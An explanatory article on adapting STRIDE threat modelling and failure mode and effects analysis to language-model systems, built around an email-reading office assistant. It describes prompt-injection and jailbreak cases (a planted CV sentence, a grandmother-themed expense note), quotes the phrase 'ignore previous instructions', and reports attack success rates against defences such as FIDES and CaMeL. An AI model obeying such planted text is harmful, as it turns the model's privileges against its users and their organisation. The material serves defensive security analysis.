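# Using STRIDE and failure mode and effects analysis on language-model systems

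## What STRIDE, FMEA and a language-model application consist of

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of security threat that software engineers work through while designing a system. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from reliability engineering. An analyst takes each part of a system, asks how it can fail, why and with what effect, and ranks the failures. Engineers now apply both methods to systems that contain a language model, a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. STRIDE was designed for Windows software and FMEA for military hardware, and some of their assumptions fit a language model badly. Using a language model to write an FMEA of another product, such as a pump or a car, is a different matter, because the model is then the analyst's tool and not the system being analysed.

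### STRIDE

STRIDE began as a memo inside Microsoft. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked every product team to look for six kinds of threat in its design before looking for the flaws in its code that would let those threats come true. The memo appeared in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade, as Adam Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*.

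Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat broadly, as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could harm the system's resources. In their terms, a vulnerability is the weakness that makes a threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. Most STRIDE work today uses "threat" more narrowly, to mean something an adversary could cause to go wrong.

The memo had examples for each category but no procedure for working through a whole design. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues for Microsoft's developer audience, paired each category with the security property it violates and gave a routine for applying the list. The last column below applies each category to an ordinary web login.

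| Category | Property violated | What the attacker does | On a web login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Claims a false identity | Puts up a copy of the login page and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changes data without authorization | Overwrites another user's account record |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Acts, and can plausibly deny it | Guesses passwords on a site that keeps no record of failed logins |
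| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Gets data meant for other people | Reads a password on its way to the server |
| Denial of service | Availability | Makes the system unusable | Floods the login program with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gains rights that nobody granted | Turns an ordinary account into an administrator's through a missing check |

Hernan and colleagues define confidentiality as data being available only to the people intended to access it. This definition applies only if somebody has decided who those people are.

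A STRIDE analysis starts from a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Processes are running programs. Data stores hold data at rest, such as files and databases. Data flows are arrows that show how data moves. Outside parties are people and systems the designer doesn't control. The analyst also draws trust boundaries, dotted lines that mark where trust changes and somebody must therefore check data or requests. Hernan and colleagues call these boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

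Then the analyst considers, for each element in the diagram, only the threats that apply to its kind. A process can be subject to all six threats, a data flow or data store to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an outside party to spoofing and repudiation. Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007) put this on one page to teach staff how to get from a diagram to a set of threats. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, adds that a data store used as a log also raises repudiation, since an attacker who deletes the log can deny everything in it.

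A small diagram of the web login has one outside party (the user with a browser), one process (the login program), and two data stores (the account records and a log of login attempts). Four data flows connect them: the name and password going in, the session cookie coming back, an account record going from the store to the program, and an entry going to the log. The first two flows cross the trust boundary between the internet and the server. The diagram gives 27 questions: two about the user, six about the program, three about each store, one more about the log, and three about each flow.

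Most of them take a minute. On the flow that carries the password in, the information disclosure threat is an eavesdropper, and the remedy is encryption. On the flow back, the analyst can use a question from a Microsoft post of August 2012 and ask whether it matters if an attacker can view what the web server sends to the browser. For a login it does, because anyone who copies the session cookie can act as the user until the cookie expires. The account record travels entirely inside the trust boundary, so a purist would skip it. Hernan and colleagues would spend less time on it but keep it on the list, because the designer may have drawn the boundary wrongly or may later move the database to another machine.

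The STRIDE categories overlap. Kohnfelder and Garg filed the unencrypted password under spoofing because the eavesdropper then impersonates the user, but an analyst working flow by flow will record the same fault as information disclosure. Hernan and colleagues classify a similar case as tampering, although denial of service would also fit, and advise readers not to get hung up over terminology. That advice is sensible for a team that wants to find faults, but it makes it harder to compare two teams' lists later.

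The team then picks a response to each threat. Shostack lists four, in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard defence such as an access control list, build a special defence (with caution), or accept the risk under the organisation's policy. Finally, the team checks that the diagram matches the finished code and that every threat has a response.

Microsoft's earlier method relied largely on brainstorming, which Shostack says left doubts about completeness and repeatability even when experts took part. The element-by-element chart was meant to address those doubts. Its content came from an unpublished analysis, by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and of cases that had reached Microsoft's security response centre. The chart in effect summarises what went wrong in conventional software up to about 2006. Shostack does not claim that it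 is universally valid. He describes it as focused on the issues for which Microsoft issues updates, and suggests that organisations with other products extend or replace it. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, still recommends STRIDE to novices but warns that it may miss important design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch.

Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a further gap. Nobody can show that components that each resist spoofing will still resist it when joined together, and in their experience, threats often appear only when components are joined.

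### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA is half a century older than STRIDE. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces it to the US military in the 1940s and a written procedure from 1949, MIL-P-1629. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, also dates it to 1949, though he found that authors disagree about when it was created and by which organisation. Some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, but Ford and Toyota were already using it by then. According to ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, NASA had adopted it by the time of the Apollo programme, and hospitals adapted it later.

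A failure mode is a way a part fails to perform its intended function or does something unintended. It is listed on the worksheet separately from its cause and its effect. For example, a worn seal is a cause, the leak is the failure mode, and the contaminated water is the effect. The fullest early account of the steps is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (MIL-STD-1629A, 1980).

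The analyst first defines the system, including what counts as a failure of each item "in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits", then draws block diagrams and lists the failure modes. The standard provides prompts for this list that apply to almost any part: operating too early, failing to operate when it should, working intermittently, failing to stop, losing output, and giving degraded output. For each mode, the analyst records the probable causes, the effects on the item itself, the next level up and the whole system, and how an operator would notice the failure. The analyst also assigns a severity category based on the worst potential consequence, from Category I (possible death or loss of the weapon system) to Category IV (an unscheduled repair). The analyst assumes that each failure is the only one in the system, but if nobody could detect it, the analyst must also consider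 the effects of a second failure.

The 1980 standard ranks failure modes by severity, or by severity and probability together. Industrial worksheets commonly bring in a third rating, for detection, and multiply all three into a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Each rating runs from 1 to 10, so the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect. The ratings are judgements on a scale, so their product is not a measurement of risk.

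*Analiza uticaja FMEA metode na smanjenje intenziteta otkaza i povećanje pouzdanosti SCP* (Lakatuš, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) contains a completed worksheet of this kind for a centrifugal pump at the municipal heating plant in Zrenjanin, Serbia. The worksheet has no column for function, which other versions include. A seal's function is to keep the water in where the rotating shaft passes through the casing. Here is the row for the seals with that function added:

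| Part | Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Keep water inside the casing | Leak | Loss of fluid, contamination | Damage or poor installation | Seal replacement | 7 | 7 | 6 | 294 |

The plant then began inspecting for leaks monthly and replacing the seals yearly. The maintenance experts rated the row again. Severity stayed at 7, because a leak is as bad as before, but occurrence fell to 5 and detection to 3, which lowered the RPN to 105. The plant's records show that the pump failed five times in the six months before the new maintenance plan and three times in the six months after, while downtime fell from 50 hours to 18. These records are thin evidence for the method, because they cover one pump with no untreated pump for comparison, but they do at least come from outside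 the worksheet.

Multiplying the ratings can rank the most severe failures last. Lakatuš and colleagues gave the bearings and the electric motor a severity of 9, the highest on the sheet, but these two came last, with 225 and 216. The seals came first even though they had the lowest severity.

*Implementation of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA) for centrifugal pump maintenance* (Emzain, Wardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports the same exercise at a waterworks in Indonesia, with ratings from three engineers. The shaft ranked first, with a score of 294, and the mechanical seal only sixth, with 224. The bearing scored 144, although it had failed fifteen times in two years and the shaft only four. The pumps were different, so the two rankings need not agree. The published scores are based on averages of the three engineers' ratings, so they don't show how much the engineers disagreed.

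### Where each method starts

A STRIDE analyst starts with an adversary and a property the adversary could violate, while an FMEA analyst starts with a part and its function. In the web login, the login program's function is to let in people who give the right password and nobody else. One of its failure modes is turning away a legitimate user, which might happen because of a full disk, an expired certificate, a programming error or an attacker's flood of requests. The FMEA analyst records all four causes in the worksheet. The STRIDE analyst finds the flood under denial of service but has no particular reason to think of the certificate.

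STRIDE can also identify threats that FMEA misses. If an attacker puts a copy of the login page on another server and collects passwords there, the attack falls under STRIDE's spoofing category. An analyst checking each part of the real system for FMEA would find no failure to record, because every part is working as its designer intended.

An adversary also makes it harder to rate how often a flaw will cause harm. Hernan and colleagues point out that an engineer might reasonably dismiss a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of showing up by accident, but an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it every time. An occurrence rating based on past breakdowns, like the one for the seals, has no obvious counterpart for attacks. The 1980 Department of Defense standard puts damage from hostile weapons into a separate task with its own worksheet. The standard also "does not apply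 to software". Engineers have since applied FMEA to software, so this exclusion doesn't determine whether FMEA suits language models, but the worksheet was originally designed for parts that wear.

### The parts of a language-model application

A language-model application is ordinary software built around a language model. One example is an office assistant that reads a company's incoming email, searches its files and can send mail. An employee might ask it to answer a supplier's question about a delivery date.

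The application code first assembles the context window, a single stream of text that holds everything the model is given for the task. The stream begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the model to be brief and never to quote salaries. The employee's request and the supplier's email follow. The model is a large file of numbers fixed in training, used to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The code picks one, appends it to the stream and runs the model again, until the output is complete. Because the code usually picks partly at random, the same context window can lead to different replies.

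In this case the first output is a request, in a format the developer specified, to search the files for the supplier's order. The code searches the retrieval index, which stores the company's documents as passages, arranged so that a query finds those with a related meaning. It copies the best matches into the context window and runs the model again. This time the output is a request to send an email, with a recipient and a text, and the code sends it. Search and sending are the assistant's tools, which are functions in ordinary code that run when the model's output contains a request for them. The model only produces text and doesn't connect to the mail server itself, so the consequences depend on what the surrounding code does with that text.

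An analyst with a STRIDE chart will notice that the supplier's email came from outside the company and is now in the same stream as the developer's instructions. An outsider can put a sentence in an email that the model follows as an instruction, which practitioners call prompt injection. An analyst with an FMEA worksheet will notice failures that involve no attacker. For example, the assistant may give the wrong delivery date or write to the wrong one of two people called Anna. But that analyst also has to fill in the function column, and "answer the supplier properly" is much less specific than the performance parameters and allowable limits that the 1980 standard requires.

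### Coverage, repeatability and ranking

Both analysts can finish their sheets for the office assistant, but it is harder to tell whether the sheets are any good. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model, and two years later Shostack still listed what to measure as an open research problem. Without such a measure, we can use three tests to judge whether a method transfers to a new kind of system.

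Coverage is whether the method finds the problems that matter. A good analysis of the office assistant would have to find both the email with a planted instruction and the reply sent to the wrong Anna by mistake. STRIDE and FMEA may each be better at finding one of these. Concern about completeness was one of Microsoft's two reasons for giving up on brainstorming.

The other reason was repeatability, meaning whether different teams get the same result from the same system. To measure this, one must first define "the same". If two teams both find the unencrypted password but file it under different STRIDE categories, counting matching labels would lower their repeatability score even though they agree about the fault.

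A method ranks problems well if its order of priority points to the right mitigations. Suppose the company can make only one of two changes this quarter. It can have a person approve every message to an outside address, or it can have the developers improve the file search so that fewer delivery dates come out wrong. The analysis is useful to the extent that its top rows point to the change that prevents more harm.

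A method can pass one test and fail another. Two teams using the same chart may agree on every row and both miss a threat that the chart omits, so repeatability is weak evidence of coverage. A complete list in a bad order is also a problem, because most teams run out of time or money before they reach the end.

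## Drawing the system and finding boundaries that can be enforced

### The office assistant as a data-flow diagram

The four standard kinds of element are enough to draw the office assistant. The employee and the supplier are outside parties. The application code, which includes the search and sending tools, is one process and the model is another. The data stores are the mailbox, the retrieval index and a settings file that holds the system prompt. Ten flows connect these elements when the assistant answers the supplier's question.

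| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier | Mailbox | An email asking for a delivery date |
| 2 | Employee | Application code | The request to answer it |
| 3 | Settings file | Application code | The system prompt |
| 4 | Mailbox | Application code | The supplier's email |
| 5 | Application code | Retrieval index | A search query |
| 6 | Retrieval index | Application code | The matching passages |
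| 7 | Application code | Model | The context window |
| 8 | Model | Application code | A tool request or a reply, as text |
| 9 | Application code | Supplier | The outgoing email |
| 10 | Application code | Employee | Confirmation that the email has gone |

An analyst familiar with web software would draw two trust boundaries. Flows 1 and 9 cross the boundary between the internet and the company's network, and flows 2 and 10 cross the boundary between the employee's computer and the server. If the company rents the model from a provider, flows 7 and 8 cross a third boundary.

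The mail server can check the email on flow 1 for malware or a forged sender. Flow 4 looks as harmless as the account record in the web login because the company owns both ends of the flow. The diagram shows the whole context window as a single arrow, flow 7. The supplier's text crossed a trust boundary on its way in, but nothing inside flow 7 enforces a distinction between that text and the developer's instructions.

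### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Security engineers have seen a similar fault with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the program sets the command first and supplies the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

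David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, so it has no separate channel for commands, and there may never be a complete fix. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, put prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection but agree that the SQL fix doesn't transfer. A parser can tell SQL commands from data because SQL has a formal grammar, which natural language lacks.

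Direct prompt injection comes in the user's own message, for example when an employee types that the ban on quoting salaries no longer applies. It overlaps with jailbreaking. Shostack's (2026) example of direct injection in *PHANTOM-B*, a user who claims that a grandmother used to teach napalm-making, is also a jailbreak by the usual definition.

Indirect prompt injection arrives in material the application reads while it works, so the attacker needs no access to the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described this route and demonstrated it on Bing's chat service. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The planted text need not look like a command. Shostack imagines an expense claim with a note about a grandmother who found it better to approve such expenses and keep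 her employees loyal. He expects a 2026 model with no other controls would approve the claim. A filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would not catch the note.

Developers can make injection harder by wrapping outside text in tags, labelling it as data or training the model to give it less weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. When Nasr's team tailored its attacks to each defence, it got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since superseded, attacks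 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without the privilege tricks into acting for them. The supplier can't search the company's files or send mail as the employee, but the assistant can do both. A planted sentence that asks for a competitor's price list lets the supplier use the assistant's rights. Analysts disagree about which STRIDE category this belongs to, but the category doesn't change the damage. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

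A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But a context window has no reliable record of who wrote which sentence, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". David C's post repeats a rule from Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule would stop the attack on the office assistant, but it would also prevent the assistant from looking up the delivery date after reading the supplier's email, because the supplier has no right to search the order files.

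### The dispute over the diagram

Shostack holds that data-flow diagrams need no extension for language models. He takes an ordinary diagram, draws a line around the parts that involve the model, and applies PHANTOM-B, his list of eight threats specific to language models. The ten flows above support him, since the ordinary symbols were enough to draw them. But the symbols alone don't lead an analyst to the prompt injection, because a purist would skip flow 4, which never leaves the company's network. In Shostack's method, the analyst finds the injection by asking how somebody could inject a prompt, which is a question from PHANTOM-B.

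Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary. For the office assistant, the analyst draws a line around that code and asks, wherever flows 2, 3, 4 and 6 cross it, who could have written the text. This identifies the supplier's email as a risk. It also identifies one that the internet boundary would miss, because flow 6 may bring in a passage from a PDF that another supplier sent last year and somebody filed. No check at this boundary can reliably recognise a planted instruction, but the code can record where each piece of text came from.

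Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram. They barely define the term, but a natural reading is a line where the check works only some of the time. Their test system resembled the office assistant. It was a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, and it read customer emails into its context window. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, then stripped the markup from retrieved documents, wrapped the emails in tags and tested again. Successful attacks fell from 80% to 15%. (Some of the category rates, such as 85%, are impossible with 30 responses per category, so the figures are approximate.)

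On the office assistant, this tag would go on flow 7 to show readers that the control there is weak, which an ordinary dotted line doesn't do. But the 15% rate applies only to one set of prompts on one model, and a supplier whose first email fails can send another.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses the tool calls, has no fixed place in the diagram because it is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. This description fits the office assistant, whose model holds the email during the task, passes parts of it on and triggers messages in the employee's name. But the element-by-element chart already assigns all six threats to a process, so also counting the model as a data store, a data flow and an actor adds no new threat category.

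The objection does change which side of the trust boundary the model is on. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations start by treating their own agents as insider threats. If the model counts as an outside party, flow 8 crosses a trust boundary, and the application code must check each tool request as it would check input from an unknown user.

Bishop Fox also gives an example where STRIDE alone is enough, an AI process that only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database. The consultancy argues that replacing it with a non-AI process would barely change the threats. That is true only while no text from outsiders can get into the database, and a later example on the same page has malicious text in a vendor's file.

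The useful additions are therefore a line around prompt assembly, where code can record origins, and a line across flow 8, where code can refuse a request. Both use existing symbols, so Shostack is right about the notation. A team that draws only network boundaries will miss both lines.

### Least privilege and human approval

Flow 8 carries only text, and nothing happens until the application code acts on it. David C therefore prioritizes safeguards that constrain the system's actions over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

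Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task needs. The office assistant could have access to order records but not to salary files, and its sending tool could accept only addresses already in the email thread. A planted request for the salary files would then fail regardless of what the model outputs.

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues (2025), checks each tool call against rules of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar tools, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. With a small open model, Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. Because Progent uses a language model to update its rules, they wrote an attack to fool that model. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though they concede that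 the attack may have been weak.

Rules about tools can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. The assistant must be able to answer the supplier, so a planted sentence can still change what the answer contains.

A person could read the answer before it goes out. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions, and an email to an outsider is irreversible. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* adds that the approval points belong on the architecture map, alongside prompt construction, memory and tools. How well this works depends on the person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which users had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond an agent's task.

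Fatigue is one likely reason, but even an alert reviewer may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain it. The employee might see a polite email with a delivery date and have no way to tell that the date came from a sentence the supplier planted.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control keeps a record of where data came from and who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a Microsoft system of this kind called FIDES. It gives every piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the system derives data z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

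z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One rule allows a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if it depends on trusted data alone. Another allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Developers choose which rules apply to each tool.

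Without further measures, the rule on trusted data would paralyse the office assistant. A model's output can depend on anything in its context window, so a single untrusted email would make every later tool request untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. The application code stores the email in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, works on the contents. For the supplier's question, the steps could be:

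1. Fetch the email and store it in a variable.
2. Have the second model extract the order number.
3. Search the files for that order.
4. Have the second model write an answer from the result.
5. Send the answer to the address that the employee gave.

A planted sentence can't add a step or change the recipient, because the planner never receives it. It can still corrupt the data. For example, it could make the second model return "payroll" instead of the order number, and the search would then fetch salaries. The rule on permitted readers blocks that reply from being sent, but only if somebody has recorded that the supplier may read the order and not the payroll.

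Some plans depend on what an email contains, such as creating a calendar entry only if the sender asks for a meeting. For these, Costa and colleagues restrict the second model to answering yes or no and let the planner read the answer. They reason that a single bit can hardly carry an instruction.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is stricter than FIDES. Its planner writes the whole plan as a program before any outside data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program, tracking where each value came from and who may read it. FIDES instead calls its planner again after every step. The planner may open a variable, but doing so marks its whole context as untrusted, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

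According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. Its developers also showed two ways to leak information past it through side channels, such as the errors a program raises.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the same benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows successful attacks after their manual review and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The basic agent puts everything into one context window.

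| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Three attacks on FIDES with checks succeeded under AgentDojo's scoring, but Costa and colleagues judged these to be scoring errors or actions that the policy allows. Their headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks. Averaged across the four settings, FIDES with checks completes about 50% of tasks, compared with about 84% for the basic agent without checks. The policy is meant to block many of the lost tasks, such as reading a file and carrying out the payment instructions in it.

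The zero also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack uses it, but a company labelling its own mailbox and files has no list of the fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to assign the labels. They also note that the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. In the office assistant, one unlabelled folder of suppliers' PDFs would therefore reopen the route through flow 6.

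Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, dispute the comparison with an undefended agent. They argue that a fair baseline should include requests for approval, because existing products such as GitHub Copilot already ask the user to approve consequential actions. Their system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner what the policies are and letting it ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten harmless tasks, the user approves the email once instead of ten actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks with no human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks. The researchers assumed that the user would approve every request on a completed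 task, so these figures don't measure how well people decide.

Other work found the approach harder to apply outside AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that require the agent to adapt as it goes. Undefended GPT-4o completed about half of them under attack, and every defence built on GPT-4o did sharply worse, often because it blocked legitimate actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

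An attacker could not add steps to that system's plan but could influence which branch the system took. In one attack, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement led the agent to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues had left out the policies on data because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. The office assistant's "send email" action has a fixed meaning, so it is better suited to this kind of control.

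Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could try FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for coding assistants. A stranger can use a public bug report to ask such an assistant for the contents of a private repository.

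Kolluri and colleagues warn that the policy check can replace human approval only for security purposes, because it doesn't catch a model's ordinary mistakes. If the employee asks the assistant to email Anna and it picks the wrong Anna, no untrusted text has influenced the choice. The email passes every check and is sent, as long as that Anna is allowed to read it.

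## Listing threats with adapted versions of STRIDE

### What a category buys in ordinary software

Once the diagram of the office assistant is finished, the analyst can start listing threats. In ordinary software, identifying a threat's STRIDE category narrows the choice of remedy. *A Generalized Threat Model for Visual Sensor Networks*, which applies STRIDE to networks of cameras, pairs spoofing with authentication and tampering with measures that protect data integrity. Similarly, encryption addresses information disclosure, logging addresses repudiation, limits on requests address denial of service, and checks on what each user may do address elevation of privilege.

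An adapted version of STRIDE should therefore help the analyst find the threats in a language-model system and assign each one to a category that still points to a control. Most of the adaptations concentrate on finding threats.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of 2019

The problem these adaptations address was visible before language models were common in products. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), published by Microsoft with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists seventeen ways a machine-learning system can fail. Eleven are intentional, meaning that an attacker causes them. They include poisoning, in which the attacker contaminates the training data, and model inversion, in which the attacker recovers private training data by querying the model. The other six are unintentional, meaning that the system produces a result that is formally correct but unsafe,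 for instance because its developers never tested it under the conditions in which it is used.

For each attack, the taxonomy records whether the attacker violates the traditional notion of access or authorization. In seven of the eleven, the attacker does not. For example, someone who reconstructs training data through careful queries uses the model as a paying customer would. These attacks fit awkwardly into STRIDE because its definitions of tampering and elevation of privilege both depend on authorization.

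Shostack disputed some of those answers in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). In one of Microsoft's examples, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray, supposedly without special privileges, so that the model's finding changes from normal to abnormal. Shostack sketched the system and pointed out that the attacker would have to write the altered image back to the clinic's image store, which takes privileges and is tampering in the ordinary sense. But he also wrote that he would not expect a STRIDE analysis to find such attacks unless the analysts had special training, so a category that fits a known attack may not help analysts think of it in the first place.

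He left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or to build a new model. Later frameworks have tried both.

### Redefining the properties

In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) keep the six STRIDE threats but redefine the security property that each one violates. They call their method STRIDE-AI. In 2026, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz gave the same name to an unrelated framework.

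STRIDE-AI (2022) starts with a list of assets from every stage of a model's life, such as raw data, labelled data and the trained model. The people responsible for each asset write down its functions and then the ways it could fail to perform them, as in an FMEA. A security analyst then matches each failure mode to the property it breaks, which determines the corresponding STRIDE threat.

Two of the new definitions depart furthest from ordinary security usage:

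- Authenticity: "The output value delivered by a model has been verifiably generated by it."
- Availability: "When presented with inputs, the model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise."

Under the 2022 definition, a model that promptly returns useless answers is unavailable, whereas a web server that promptly returns a wrong answer is still available in the ordinary sense. The broader definition lets the analyst record failures that involve no attacker, as Mauri and Damiani often do. For example, they file defective requirements documents under denial of service, even though they know of no direct attack on such documents. The office assistant's wrong delivery date could also be filed under denial of service.

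The wording is harder to apply to a language model than to the system Mauri and Damiani analysed, which predicts hardware failures at solar power plants. An invented citation has an author, a title and a journal, so it is easy to tell from random noise, but it is useless. Mauri and Damiani comment that outputs should reflect the model's intended purpose, which suggests that the citation does break availability. The definition of authenticity is similarly hard to apply. The false citation is authentic in that the model verifiably generated it, but Mauri and Damiani also comment that authenticity implies some confidence that a model's predictions are valid. One analyst could reasonably file the citation under denial of service and another under spoofing.

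The category also depends on which asset the attacker reaches. Mauri and Damiani's general mapping puts attacks on labelled data under spoofing and tampering. For raw data it lists spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, but not tampering, although one of the attacks cited there stealthily modifies raw data. Their solar example does list tampering for raw data, so the omission is probably an oversight. An analyst who used the general mapping as a checklist would also leave out tampering with raw data.

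### Reinterpreting the categories

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep STRIDE's letters but change what each one stands for. The analyst marks the trust boundaries on the diagram and goes through the new list at each one. The analyst then draws attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it, and chooses mitigations based on a risk score.

Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) also reinterpret the STRIDE letters in *LLM in the Middle*, after reviewing 198 works on attacks and defences. They start from a scenario, such as a chatbot on a user's device or an agent with access to email. For each risk in the scenario, they record one or more STRIDE letters, a severity score, the attack strategy and possible defences.

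| Category | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Moia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model Impersonation: a fake service poses as a trusted model and collects users' prompts | The attacker poses as a legitimate user, developer or administrator to misuse the model |
| Tampering | Data/Model Poisoning: the attacker plants material that permanently changes the model's behaviour | The attacker manipulates training or retrieved data, the model's inputs or outputs, or its environment |
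| Repudiation | Provenance Loss: nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause | The attacker escapes discovery because logging or authentication is missing or weak |
| Information disclosure | Model Inversion: repeated queries recover memorised training data | The attacker extracts sensitive training or retrieved data through prompts or reverse engineering |
| Denial of service | Resource Exhaustion: inputs designed to use as much computation as possible | The attacker exhausts resources or floods the interface |
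| Elevation of privilege | Alignment Bypass: a prompt defeats the model's safety training | The attacker gains unauthorized control of the model or of system resources |

The categories in STRIDE-AI (2026) are narrower than the ones they replace. Model Inversion concerns data that the model memorised in training. If the office assistant finds a salary file in the retrieval index and mails it to the supplier, the model may never have trained on that file, so an analyst using the new category would have no reason to look for the leak. Similarly, Model Impersonation doesn't bring to mind an email with a forged sender. An analyst who used only the new list would not be prompted to consider some threats that the old list covers. Moia and colleagues avoid this by including retrieved data under information disclosure and false users under spoofing.

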